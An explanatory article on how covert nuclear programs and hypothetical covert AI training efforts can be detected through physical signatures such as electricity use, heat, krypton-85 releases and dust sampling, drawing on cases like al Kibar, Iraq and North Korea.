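# Physical signatures of covert nuclear and covert AI programs

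## What is a physical signature, and when does it lead to detection?

A physical signature is a measurable effect that lets an outsider infer that an activity is taking place. A uranium enrichment plant occupies a building, draws electricity, releases traces of the material inside it, and depends on specialised parts that someone had to buy. A data center that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models also occupies a building, draws a great deal of electricity, gives off nearly all of it as heat, and holds thousands of chips with a purchase history. States and international inspectors look for these signatures when they search for covert programs. A covert program is a state-backed effort that a government hides from other states or from inspectors, in breach of an agreement or of its own declared policy. States and inspectors have searched for covert nuclear programs for more than fifty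 years, but work on detecting covert AI programs is still largely done by researchers, who are studying how governments could police a limit on the most powerful models if they ever agreed on one.

### From effect to action

Four things have to happen before a signature can stop a covert program. The activity has to produce an effect that reaches beyond the people who run it. A sensor or a person has to pick up that effect. An analyst has to attribute it to the forbidden activity and rule out innocent activities that look similar. Finally, the evidence has to be strong enough, and arrive early enough, for a government or an international body to act on it. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, all four together would succeed only about two times in three. A long list of signatures is therefore a poor guide to the odds of detection without some knowledge of the later steps.

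Syria's secret reactor at al Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates, was visible to satellites for years before analysts could identify it. Taipei Times (2007) reported that a satellite photograph, released by a company after the site's destruction, showed the main building well under way in September 2003. A senior US intelligence official said in 2007 that American analysts had studied the site closely since construction began but could not tell whether it was connected to nuclear weapons. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) explains that, from above, the building showed no massive electricity supply, ventilation or cooling system, the features by which analysts would normally recognise a reactor. The officials at that briefing dated the building's discovery later, to an imagery search that followed a tip in 2005. Analysts identified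 the reactor in the spring of 2007, about three and a half years after the company's photograph was taken, when the United States obtained dozens of handheld pictures of the building's interior and exterior. They matched the doors, windows and ducts in these pictures to the overhead images, and found that the tube openings for control rods and fuel were laid out as in North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon.

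Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, maintained that satellites would have identified the site even without the photographs. In remarks reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), he said that analysts had already marked it as suspicious and that the cooling pipes Syria laid to the river that spring would have removed most doubt. Jeffrey Lewis, who publishes Arms Control Wonk, distrusts accounts that make the agency look so good, and nobody can now test what analysts would have concluded without the photographs.

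Even then, the officials at the briefing had high confidence that the building was a reactor but only low confidence that its plutonium was for weapons. They believed it was, and could think of no other use for it, but they had found no plant nearby for separating the plutonium and no other part of a weapons program. How much proof is enough to act on depends on who is deciding and what they fear. Washington was weighing diplomacy combined with the threat of force, while Israel, which had shared intelligence with the United States and regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence, bombed the building on 6 September 2007.

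An example from AI has to be hypothetical. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates the electricity use of sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips. With cooling, they need about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as twenty American households. They would stand out on their own meter because, unlike most businesses, they run day and night. Behind the meter of a much larger customer, the utility would measure their use only as part of a total that doesn't show the chips separately. Parshall treats such a group as not directly detectable from load data and relies instead on physical inspection of candidate sites. The calculation assumes that a utility would overlook the chips if the customer used at least five times as much power as they do, but nobody has measured this threshold.

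### The two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, to sustain its chain reaction. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, getting this material is the hardest step, and designing and assembling the weapon is simple by comparison. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and emit radiation, so inspectors can track them more easily than most goods. For both reasons, international inspection concentrates on the material.

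One route is to enrich uranium. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variant) that splits readily enough for a bomb. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges that separate the two isotopes by weight. An official at the Syria briefing said that a nuclear power plant needs just under 4 percent uranium-235 and a weapon about 90 percent, and that to get from one to the other "you just keep spinning". Because the same kind of machine serves both purposes, an enrichment plant does not prove that a state has a weapons program. Attribution depends on what the plant produces and whether the state has reported it.

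The other route is to breed plutonium, which hardly occurs in nature. When uranium fuel sits in a working reactor, some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The operator then has to remove the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive, and chemically separate the plutonium in a reprocessing plant. This route therefore needs a supply of uranium, a reactor and a reprocessing plant. At al Kibar, the analysts had found only the reactor.

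The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses in processing. The agency also estimates how long a state with all the necessary plants ready would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. A warning that arrives later than this may come too late to stop the state from making a weapon.

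### The stages of frontier AI development

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Their development starts with chips, specialised processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The developer installs them in a data center, a building with the power and cooling to run them. During the training run, the chips process a vast body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, batch by batch, to improve its output. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are a computer file. In the last stage people use the model, which also requires chips, a few for one copy and a great many for a service with millions of users.

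An AI program's physical signature is largest at the beginning, when chips pass through factories and customs and the data center is a visible structure. The weights it produces fit on ordinary storage devices, and anyone who holds them can copy them. A nuclear program, by contrast, ends with kilograms of radioactive metal.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, times the duration in seconds. Parshall considers a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (a one followed by 27 zeros). At the lower numerical precision that saves computing time, an H100 chip can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second. If the chips reach 40 percent of that speed and run continuously for 740 days, the run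 requires about 19,800 chips. Half as many chips would take twice as long, so a state could use a smaller and less conspicuous site by accepting a longer run.

Chips differ in speed, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would provide the same computing capacity. The conversion matters when counting servers, because Parshall estimates that the DGX B200, a newer Nvidia server with eight chips, equals about 18 H100e. As a guide to what counts as large, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its analysis to uses of thousands of AI chips over multiple months.

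All these chips used to have to be close together. In conventional training, the machines combine their adjustments after every batch of data, and over long distances this constant traffic would slow them down. Distributed training loosens this requirement by splitting one run among separate sites, which researchers call islands. Each island holds a full copy of the model, trains it alone for a number of steps, and only occasionally exchanges its changes with the others. The copy has to fit into a single island's memory, which limits the size of the model, and a smaller model needs more computation to reach the same performance. Nobody knows the exact overhead at frontier scale, and Parshall relies on a simulation to estimate it. Distributed training therefore lets a developer replace one conspicuous data center with many modest sites, each with a much weaker signature.

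### Completeness and correctness

When a state reports its nuclear material to the IAEA, inspectors check whether the report is correct and complete. It is correct if what the state declared is true, meaning that the stated amount of uranium is in the stated place and nobody has diverted any of it. It is complete if the state has declared everything it was supposed to declare. Parshall applies the same two tests to AI, where a declaration is correct if the declared chips are doing what their owner reported, and complete if it accounts for every chip that could train a model. AI chips that are neither declared nor monitored are hidden compute, or "dark compute" in Parshall's title.

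Covert programs are mainly a completeness problem, because a state that wants to cheat has good reason to do it where inspectors don't go. At a declared site, inspectors have a list of what should be there, along with measuring equipment, seals and cameras. To find an undeclared site, they have to search the whole country without a list. They can determine whether a declared stock is intact by measuring it, within the accuracy of their instruments, but they can never prove that nothing exists elsewhere. Each search that finds nothing only makes that more credible. The IAEA acknowledges in its safeguards glossary that absolute assurance is not possible.

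The IAEA's older system concentrated on declared facilities and, as Baker recounts, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform program to verify completeness as well as correctness. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Completeness is still harder to verify. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 of the states under comprehensive inspection agreements had such a protocol in force that year. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. This indicates how much work the broader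 conclusion takes even when a state has accepted the stronger rules, and is not an accusation against the 61.

The two problems overlap somewhat. A state can secretly make plutonium by putting undeclared uranium into a reactor that inspectors visit. Similarly, a developer could carry out an unreported training run in a known data center. Baker and colleagues treat this as one half of the problem of undeclared use, with hidden data centers and scattered collections of chips as the other half. Completeness also depends on where the duty to declare begins. Full nuclear safeguards start only once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. A draft AI agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Parshall uses as a benchmark, would leave clusters below 16 H100e unregistered. A cluster just under that limit could therefore take part in a forbidden run without ever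 being registered.

### A historical record and a set of estimates

As of early December 2026, no treaty restricting frontier AI training is in force, and governments are still arguing about whether to have one. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States saw no need for global controls (The Irish Times, 2026, *Are global controls needed for AI?*), while China was not opposed to oversight within the United Nations. On 2 December, Fauchet was still urging the leading companies to agree on limits and a way to verify them (2026, *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, opinion article).

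No AI treaty exists yet, so there is no record of violations that inspectors caught or missed. Evidence about AI comes instead from engineering estimates like Parshall's, experience with export controls on chips, and analogies with other weapons. Baker and colleagues find that many of the technologies for checking AI chips still have to be built or stress-tested.

In the nuclear case, Baker's review found no known major failure of the strongest inspection systems. It also found that the weapons programs that earlier systems missed were all discovered or ended before they produced a bomb. This evidence is limited because the strongest systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and the record cannot include programs that nobody discovered. Baker is fairly hopeful that, with enough preparation, AI verification could become as manageable as nuclear verification has been.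 But that argument relies largely on inspectors checking chips they can access, so it gives less reason for confidence about chips whose location they do not know.

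## What signatures does making bomb fuel leave?

Both routes to a bomb begin with a mine and mill, which extract uranium from ore, and a conversion plant, which puts it in the chemical form the enrichment plant or reactor needs. Some of these plants are far easier to find than others. A reactor that makes enough plutonium for one bomb a year produces about 25 megawatts of heat, whereas a centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year can run on about as much electricity as two dozen American homes.

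A bomb's worth here means the IAEA's significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 percent uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, which a state would have to process much further, the significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Inspectors use these figures to plan their work. They are not the minimum needed for an explosion, and states with existing arsenals could make more than one weapon from a significant quantity, according to the US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005).

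### Mines and conversion plants

Satellites can easily identify uranium mines and mills. The National Academies estimate that a program aiming at ten significant quantities a year would need 40 to 80 tonnes of natural uranium annually. But mining is legal and most uranium goes to power stations, so a mine points to a covert program only if the state should have reported it and didn't. States with an additional protocol have to give the IAEA information about their mines, so a satellite photograph of an undeclared mine in one of those states would be evidence of a violation. Extra ore from a declared mine would be harder to notice.

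The amount of natural uranium needed for a bomb depends on how thoroughly the enrichment plant extracts the uranium-235. Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). Kemp (2008) calculates in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* that making 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium takes 7,000 SWU from 3.7 tonnes of natural uranium, 4,700 SWU from 5.7 tonnes, or 3,500 SWU from 20 tonnes. A state short of centrifuges can therefore compensate by using more uranium, but it then has more mining and conversion to hide.

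The conversion plant turns uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed. R. Scott Kemp, then at Princeton University, proposed searching for this plant instead of the centrifuges it supplies. The gas in its pipes is above atmospheric pressure, so any leak goes outward, where the gas reacts with moisture in the air and forms fine particles of uranyl fluoride. There should be hardly any background, because uranyl fluoride in the air comes from human activity and rain soon removes most of it. Detecting uranium alone would not reveal the plant, because wind-blown dust contains uranium everywhere, with the same mix of isotopes as the plant's.

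To estimate how far away a plant could be detected, Kemp assumed that it converts 12.5 tonnes of uranium a year and leaks 0.24 grams for every kilogram of uranium, the rate of an American plant of the 1960s. He calculated a leak of just under 4 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride a year, or about 10 grams a day. He then modeled how the leak would spread through the atmosphere, using weather records for Texas in January 2003. At a distance of 200 to 300 kilometers, the resulting uranyl fluoride particles would make up about one billionth of the solid matter floating in city air. Many laboratory methods are that sensitive, but Kemp could not identify one that would certainly work for uranyl fluoride at such a low concentration. He also had to assume that no legitimate conversion plant nearby would confuse the result.

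The leak rate was the weakest assumption. *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions* (Kemp, 2010) collected measured releases from commercial plants. One at Metropolis, Illinois, which Kemp describes as notoriously leaky, released about 16 grams per tonne of uranium, and one at Port Hope in Canada released less than 4. His earlier estimate had assumed 240. Because the concentration in the air falls in proportion to the leak, the particles at 200 to 300 kilometers would be about 15 to 65 times scarcer than he first calculated. Most of the methods he had in mind, which detect between one part in a billion and one part in ten billion, would then miss them. An inexperienced team working in secret might run a leakier plant than a commercial operator, so the idea may still have some use, but the original range looks optimistic.

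A burst container can release up to 100,000 times as much as routine operation. But a plant that supplies one bomb a year fills only about one large cylinder in that time, so it may never have such an accident.

### Why centrifuge plants are hard to find

The first large enrichment plants pumped uranium gas through long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. This method, gaseous diffusion, needs huge buildings and so much electricity that the plants are easy to detect. The National Academies consider it highly unlikely that a state would choose this method for a secret program unless it could not get centrifuges.

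By their estimate, a centrifuge plant producing ten significant quantities a year would need about 10,000 machines, 10,000 square meters of floor and 300 kilowatts of electricity. Its floor area and power demand would be comparable to those of many large commercial and industrial buildings. A plant producing one significant quantity a year would need 1,000 machines, 1,000 square meters of floor (about four tennis courts) and 30 kilowatts.

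The average power demand can also be worked out from the separative work:

average power = SWU per year × kilowatt-hours per SWU ÷ 8,760 hours

One significant quantity takes about 5,000 SWU, slightly more than Kemp's middle figure of 4,700, because his 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium contain 22.5 kilograms of uranium-235 rather than 25. A plant that draws 30 kilowatts all year uses about 263,000 kilowatt-hours, or 53 per SWU, which is close to the round figure of 50 that people in the industry usually give for modern centrifuges. With less efficient machines that use 100 kilowatt-hours per SWU, the plant would still need only 57 kilowatts. The usual round figure for gaseous diffusion is 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, or about 1,400 kilowatts for the same output.

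Thirty kilowatts is close to the 26 that Parshall calculated for sixteen H100 chips, and a utility would have similar trouble noticing it within a larger customer's total electricity use. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, but spread over 1,000 square meters of roof, that is only 30 watts per square meter, about 3 percent of what the midday sun delivers. Kemp therefore finds nothing in a centrifuge plant's appearance or infrared signature that would distinguish it from other industrial buildings.

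The plant also leaks very little. Most of its pipes are below atmospheric pressure, so a small hole lets air in rather than uranium out. In his later paper, Kemp reports measured releases of 0.015 grams of uranium per thousand SWU at a commercial site in Capenhurst, England. At that rate, enriching the uranium for one bomb would release less than a tenth of a gram, and the site's newest machines would release about 4 thousandths of a gram. Much of this uranium escapes when workers connect and disconnect cylinders, most of which hold natural or depleted uranium, so only part of the release would carry the isotopic mark of enrichment. Kemp warns against generalising from one site, and a careless operator could release more, but even a tenfold increase would put less than a gram a year into the open air.

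In 2008, Kemp knew of no published way to detect or identify a centrifuge plant from more than a few kilometers away. Governments may have secret methods. Without them, an investigator has to rely on evidence from outside the plant, such as the uranium supply, purchases of centrifuge parts and accounts from people who know about the plant.

### The heat of a plutonium reactor

A reactor cannot make plutonium without making heat. The neutrons that turn uranium-238 into plutonium come from splitting uranium-235, and each split releases energy. The National Academies calculate that making ten significant quantities of plutonium a year requires a reactor that produces about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city. One significant quantity a year would therefore require about 25 megawatts, or roughly one megawatt-day of heat per gram of plutonium. Better engineering cut the electricity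 needed for enrichment about fiftyfold, but no comparable improvement is available for plutonium production, because the splits that supply the neutrons also release the heat.

| Plant making one significant quantity a year | Average power |
|---|---|
| Centrifuges at 53 kilowatt-hours per SWU | 30 kilowatts of electricity |
| Centrifuges at 100 kilowatt-hours per SWU | 57 kilowatts of electricity |
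| Gaseous diffusion at 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU | 1,400 kilowatts of electricity |
| Plutonium reactor | 25,000 kilowatts of heat |

The operator has to release this heat continuously, usually through cooling towers or into a river or the sea, and infrared sensors on satellites can detect it. Even if a state hid the reactor building, which the National Academies consider unlikely, it would still have to release the waste heat somewhere. The Academies call it practically impossible to disguise the construction and operation of a plutonium production plant.

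That judgement is strongest for a sizeable reactor that is already running. A reactor under construction is cold, so infrared images would have given no warning of the building at al Kibar before it started up. A smaller reactor produces less heat but takes longer to make enough fuel for a bomb, about five years at 5 megawatts. Many factories and power stations also give off heat, so an analyst who finds a warm spot still has to work out what is causing it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) reports that newer commercial satellites carry thermal sensors and that software for analysing their images shows early promise. Detection without human analysts remains difficult, partly because states deliberately hide what they are doing.

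### Krypton-85 from reprocessing

A conventional reprocessing plant has a long, narrow building with thick walls to contain the radiation, and satellites may spot it during construction. But a state could also convert an existing industrial building, which would look like any other from above and would not be noticeably warm (Schoeppner 2018, *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*), so the best remaining signature is a gas.

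Workers at a reprocessing plant cut up the used fuel and dissolve it in acid, which releases gases trapped in the fuel, including radioactive krypton-85. Krypton-85 has a half-life of 10.8 years, so it is still present in fuel that has cooled for years. It is a noble gas and hardly reacts with anything, so ordinary filters do not stop it and rain does not wash it out of the air. Fuel that holds 8 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium typically contains about 7.5 grams of krypton-85, and a plant normally releases all of it. Filters let through only about three billionths of the radioactive caesium-137 in the same fuel.

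A 2004 study by Martin Kalinowski and colleagues measured krypton-85 at various distances from a reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, Germany. Schoeppner combines their results with a figure for the plant at Tokai, Japan, to show how much plutonium a plant must separate before a monitoring station can reliably detect the separation.

| Distance from the plant | Smallest detectable rate | Time to separate 8 kilograms at that rate | Plant |
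|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 km | 2 grams a week | about 80 years | Karlsruhe |
| 5 km | 40 grams a week | about 4 years | Karlsruhe |
| 40 km | 200 grams a week | about 1 year | Karlsruhe |
| 60 km | 6,300 grams a week | about 10 days | Tokai |
| 130 km | 1,000 grams a week | about 2 months | Karlsruhe |

A plant making one significant quantity a year separates about 150 grams a week. Based on the Karlsruhe figures, a station 5 kilometers away would detect it easily, while one 40 kilometers away would just miss it. These distances vary with local winds. To be detectable from 60 kilometers away, a plant at Tokai would have to work six times as fast as a plant at Karlsruhe would to be detectable from 130 kilometers away.

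Krypton-85 was a better signature in the 1950s, when British and American aircraft collected air over the Soviet Union to estimate its plutonium production, because there was little of the gas in the atmosphere. Reprocessing plants then released it faster than it decayed, until the total levelled off around 2005. The plume from a small plant now disappears into this background within a few hundred kilometers. Releases from large legal plants also cause sudden peaks downwind, so an unusually high reading in southern Germany, for example, may come from the French plant at La Hague.

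An operator could in principle capture the krypton before it left the building. Experimental equipment has removed 99 percent or more of it, but Schoeppner knows of no plant that uses such equipment routinely. Capture is expensive, there is little experience with it at full scale, and a failure could release a large amount of krypton at once. Even without capture, failing to detect krypton is weak evidence that no reprocessing is happening, because the wind may have carried the gas away from the detector.

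Used fuel also contains tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. About 70 percent of it leaves a plant as water in the liquid and gaseous waste, and inspectors can look for it in a river downstream of a known site. Tritium is less useful for finding an unknown site, because a careful operator can store the waste water in tanks.

### Building the weapon

Once a state has the fissile material, the remaining work leaves much less to find. The National Academies mention the American assembly plant at Pantex, which has distinctive cells built to contain an accidental explosion. But a state that accepted greater danger to its workers could shape the components and assemble the weapon in almost any large building. Allison and Herzog note that this work can be done in small laboratories or at scattered sites.

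Fissile material emits neutrons and gamma rays, but detectors can pick these up from about 100 meters away at most, and shielding reduces that distance. A building the size of a house could hold enough material for hundreds of weapons. Uranium and plutonium are therefore easiest to find while a state is making them, and inspectors who miss the production plants are much less likely to find the material afterward.

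### What inspectors learn from dust

Detection becomes much more likely once inspectors are inside a suspect building. Handling uranium or plutonium spreads tiny particles, which settle on walls, floors and equipment. Inspectors collect these particles by wiping surfaces with filter paper. This method, called swipe sampling, is the most common form of environmental sampling, which involves collecting dust, water or air and measuring the isotopes in it.

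In the laboratory, analysts use a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight, to measure the isotopes in individual particles. They test the particles one at a time because an average over all the dust would hide a few specks of enriched uranium among the natural uranium. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, so a particle with 60 percent must have come from an enrichment plant.

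Uranium-236 is almost absent from nature but forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, so a particle that contains it probably includes uranium that has been in a reactor. A book on nuclear forensics from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2018) includes a plot of uranium-236 against uranium-235 for individual particles. In plutonium, the mix of isotopes indicates how long the fuel was in the reactor. Plutonium also decays slowly into other elements, which reprocessing removes, so analysts can estimate when it was last purified. They can then check these results against a state's account of what it did and when.

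The ratio of isotopes in a uranium particle hardly changes over decades, because half of any quantity of uranium-235 takes about 700 million years to decay. The particle itself can be lost when someone cleans, repaints or demolishes the building, and there is no standard figure for how long particles remain. Traces last a long time in material that survives intact. For example, SIPRI shows a measurement of plutonium in a plate of uranium metal from the German nuclear program of the 1940s.

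The National Academies consider it highly likely that sampling at a suspect site would detect any significant undeclared enrichment or reprocessing there. This depends mainly on inspectors already knowing which building to enter and being able to get into it. Inspectors also can't tell from a particle alone how it arrived. Second-hand equipment can carry enriched uranium from one country to another, so they have to compare the particles with the equipment's history before concluding that uranium was enriched at the site.

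### Material accountancy and its margin of error

At declared plants, the IAEA's basic method is material accountancy, which resembles a shop's stocktaking. Inspectors take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what is there at the end:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no losses, a plant's books would match inspectors' measurements exactly if nobody had diverted material. In an example from the National Academies, an enrichment plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium containing 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. It produces 4 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium, containing 3.6 kilograms of uranium-235, and 996 kilograms of depleted uranium, containing the other 3.5. If the operator secretly removed a kilogram of the enriched uranium, the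 uranium-235 in the books would no longer match what inspectors measured.

Measurements are imperfect, and some material sticks to pipes or ends up in waste. Schoeppner puts the uncertainty at a reprocessing plant at about 1 percent. A large plant can handle around 10 tonnes of plutonium a year, and 1 percent of that is 100 kilograms, more than twelve significant quantities. At a small plant that separated 80 kilograms a year, 1 percent would be a tenth of a significant quantity.

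A state cannot safely hide as much material as the full margin of error, though. The National Academies imagine a state with 100 tonnes of material, which inspectors can estimate only to within 2 tonnes with 95 percent confidence. If the state hides 0.4 tonnes, it has a 94 percent chance of escaping statistical detection. If it hides the full 2 tonnes, its chance falls to 50 percent, because the inspectors' estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. As a rough rule, a state can be confident of hiding an amount equal to about a fifth of the uncertainty. In this example that is 0.4 tonnes, which would be enough for dozens of weapons if the material was plutonium.

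The National Academies doubt that the uncertainty in estimates of a country's total stock can fall below about 2 percent for plutonium and 4 percent for highly enriched uranium. The United States had 2.8 tonnes less plutonium than the amount calculated from its records, a gap equal to 2.5 percent of all the plutonium it had produced or acquired. A mixture of poor measurements, bad record-keeping and plutonium that went into waste probably explains the gap, rather than theft.

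Scientists can check the records against physical evidence. In a graphite reactor, neutrons gradually alter impurities such as titanium in the graphite. By measuring the titanium isotopes, scientists can reportedly estimate the reactor's lifetime plutonium production to within 2 percent. For the nine old American reactors of this type, which made about 76 tonnes, the error would still be around 1.5 tonnes, or almost 190 significant quantities.

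Besides accounting for material, inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the points where someone could remove it, and interim checks meant to catch a sudden removal before the next full stocktaking. Checks at declared plants also help inspectors detect covert ones, because a secret enrichment plant needs a supply of uranium hexafluoride. If inspectors account for all the declared supply, the state has to import the material illegally or build a secret conversion plant, which adds another signature.

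### Searching a whole country through its air

Sampling works so well inside buildings that it could naturally be extended to a whole country, an approach called wide-area environmental sampling. A group working for the IAEA and representing 26 member states studied it in 1999, using known releases from existing facilities to estimate what covert ones would emit. The group judged air to be more promising to sample than soil, vegetation or water.

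The group found reprocessing much easier to detect than centrifuge enrichment, according to a summary by the National Academies. In stable weather, a continuous air sampler could detect krypton-85 from a small reprocessing plant more than 100 kilometers downwind. The group considered a million square kilometers of the Middle East and excluded the parts that lacked the roads, electricity and people to support a secret plant. In the rest, 26 stations would have a high chance of detecting reprocessing. For centrifuges, the group assumed that a plant making 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year would release between 0.01 and 1 gram of it. Even at the upper end, the same number of stations could cover only a tiny fraction of the region. The measured releases at Capenhurst fall toward the lower end of that range, so the upper-end estimate may overstate the stations' coverage.

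Schoeppner's later calculations are less encouraging about krypton as well. He finds that the plume from a plant separating a significant quantity in a month stands out from today's background over an average area of about 23,000 square kilometers. For a plant that takes a year, the area shrinks to about 850 square kilometers, equal to a circle with a radius of only 16 kilometers. Real plumes are longer and narrower, so a station can detect a plant from far away on some days and miss it on most others.

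The cost of fixed stations depends on these areas. The international network for detecting nuclear explosions needs only 80 air-sampling stations, 1,000 to 2,000 kilometers apart, to monitor the whole world for radioactive xenon and other traces. Each costs $1 million to $2 million to set up and up to $200,000 a year to run. Krypton stations would have to be about 300 kilometers apart, so Europe alone would need hundreds. An operator who knew where the stations were could also wait for a wind that would carry the krypton away from them.

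Schoeppner therefore proposes collecting air at random places that change every day. The chance that one sample detects the plant is the area of its plume divided by the area of the region. In a region of 10 million square kilometers, about the size of China or the United States, a sample has roughly a 0.23 percent chance of landing in the plume of the one-month plant. At fifty samples a day, or 1,500 a month, the chance that all of them miss is 0.9977 to the power of 1,500, or about 3 percent. Schoeppner more cautiously estimates that fifty samples a day have a 90 percent chance of detecting the plant.

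The slower plant is harder to detect, even though inspectors have a full year. With fifty samples a day, they would find it only about half the time. For a 90 percent chance, they would need around 150 a day, or nearly 55,000 in a year. Schoeppner considers the search virtually impossible in Europe because of its large legal plants. He expects that if all reprocessing ended, the background would decay enough in 30 years for inspectors to need only a tenth as many samples.

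The 1997 Model Additional Protocol gave the IAEA a legal basis for wide-area sampling, subject to approval by the agency's Board of Governors. Yet Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, found that nobody had deployed a robust system. He attributes this to high costs, the limits of detectors, uncertainty about signal strength, and the ease with which a state could take countermeasures. Because countermeasures are easy, he expects long-term verification to rely on other methods. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, no device exists that can reliably find and measure reprocessing from far away.

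The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2023) urged the US nuclear security agency to prioritize methods for detecting new enrichment techniques and small or unusual reprocessing plants. For now, air sampling is most practical when inspectors already know where to look. Schoeppner calculates that two or three krypton stations downwind of an officially closed reprocessing plant would be enough to check that it stays closed.

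## Which signatures exposed real nuclear programs, and which were missed?

Outsiders uncovered the main known covert nuclear programs through a mixture of satellite images, dust samples, purchases, informers and, in Iraq's case, a war. The dates given here are approximate because people disagree about when a program begins, and an intelligence agency may know about a plant for years before its government says so publicly.

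### Iraq's electromagnetic plants

Iraq began secret enrichment work in about 1982, the year after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. Its main method used calutrons, machines that send a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve more sharply than the uranium-238 atoms and land in a different place. The United States had enriched uranium this way during the Second World War but gave it up because it takes a lot of electricity and labour. Western analysts did not expect anyone to revive it.

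IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, about twice a year in the 1980s. They went to the buildings Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in others nearby. The first large calutron plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Its demand for power should have made it easier to spot than a centrifuge plant, but the electricity came through an underground cable from a substation several kilometers away, and the site had no security fence. Coalition aircraft bombed Tarmiya in the 1991 Gulf War without knowing what it was for.

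American scientists reportedly found traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of foreign hostages whom Iraq had held at Tuwaitha in 1990. After the Gulf War, a defector described the program. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, and Iraq admitted the program the following month. American planners had listed two nuclear targets when the air war began, and inspectors eventually found more than twenty nuclear sites.

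Dust was probably the most useful signature that inspectors missed. They did not routinely take swipe samples before 1991, but if the hostages' clothes picked up particles at Tuwaitha, swipes there would probably have picked them up too. Allison and Herzog write that the program also exposed a gap in the monitoring of Iraq's purchases abroad.

### North Korea's plutonium and centrifuges

North Korea started building a small plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon in about 1980, and American analysts saw it in satellite images within about two years. In 1985 North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it promised not to make nuclear weapons, but it did not accept full inspections until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990.

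Inspectors took swipe samples at North Korea's reprocessing plant. The age of the plutonium traces indicated that the country had separated plutonium several times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the waste also did not match those in the plutonium that North Korea had shown inspectors. The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two sites where North Korea appeared to have hidden waste from the undeclared work. When the agency asked to visit the sites in early 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

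Inspectors could tell from the dust that North Korea's declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. The amount depended on how much fuel North Korea had removed from the reactor, and the inspectors never got the access they needed to find out. Outside estimates ranged from very little plutonium to enough for one or two bombs.

North Korea's enrichment program was much harder to confirm. The country acquired centrifuge technology in the late 1990s, and the United States accused it of secret enrichment in 2002, based largely on its purchases. North Korea denied this for years. In November 2010 it showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a hall at Yongbyon that held about 2,000 centrifuges. His hosts said they had started building it in April 2009.

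The hall was inside an old fuel factory at the most closely watched nuclear site in the country. Satellite images showed the building but could not show the machines inside. Hecker's hosts claimed a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. Even at 100 kilowatt-hours per SWU, the centrifuges would need only about 90 kilowatts, too little to stand out at a working nuclear complex.

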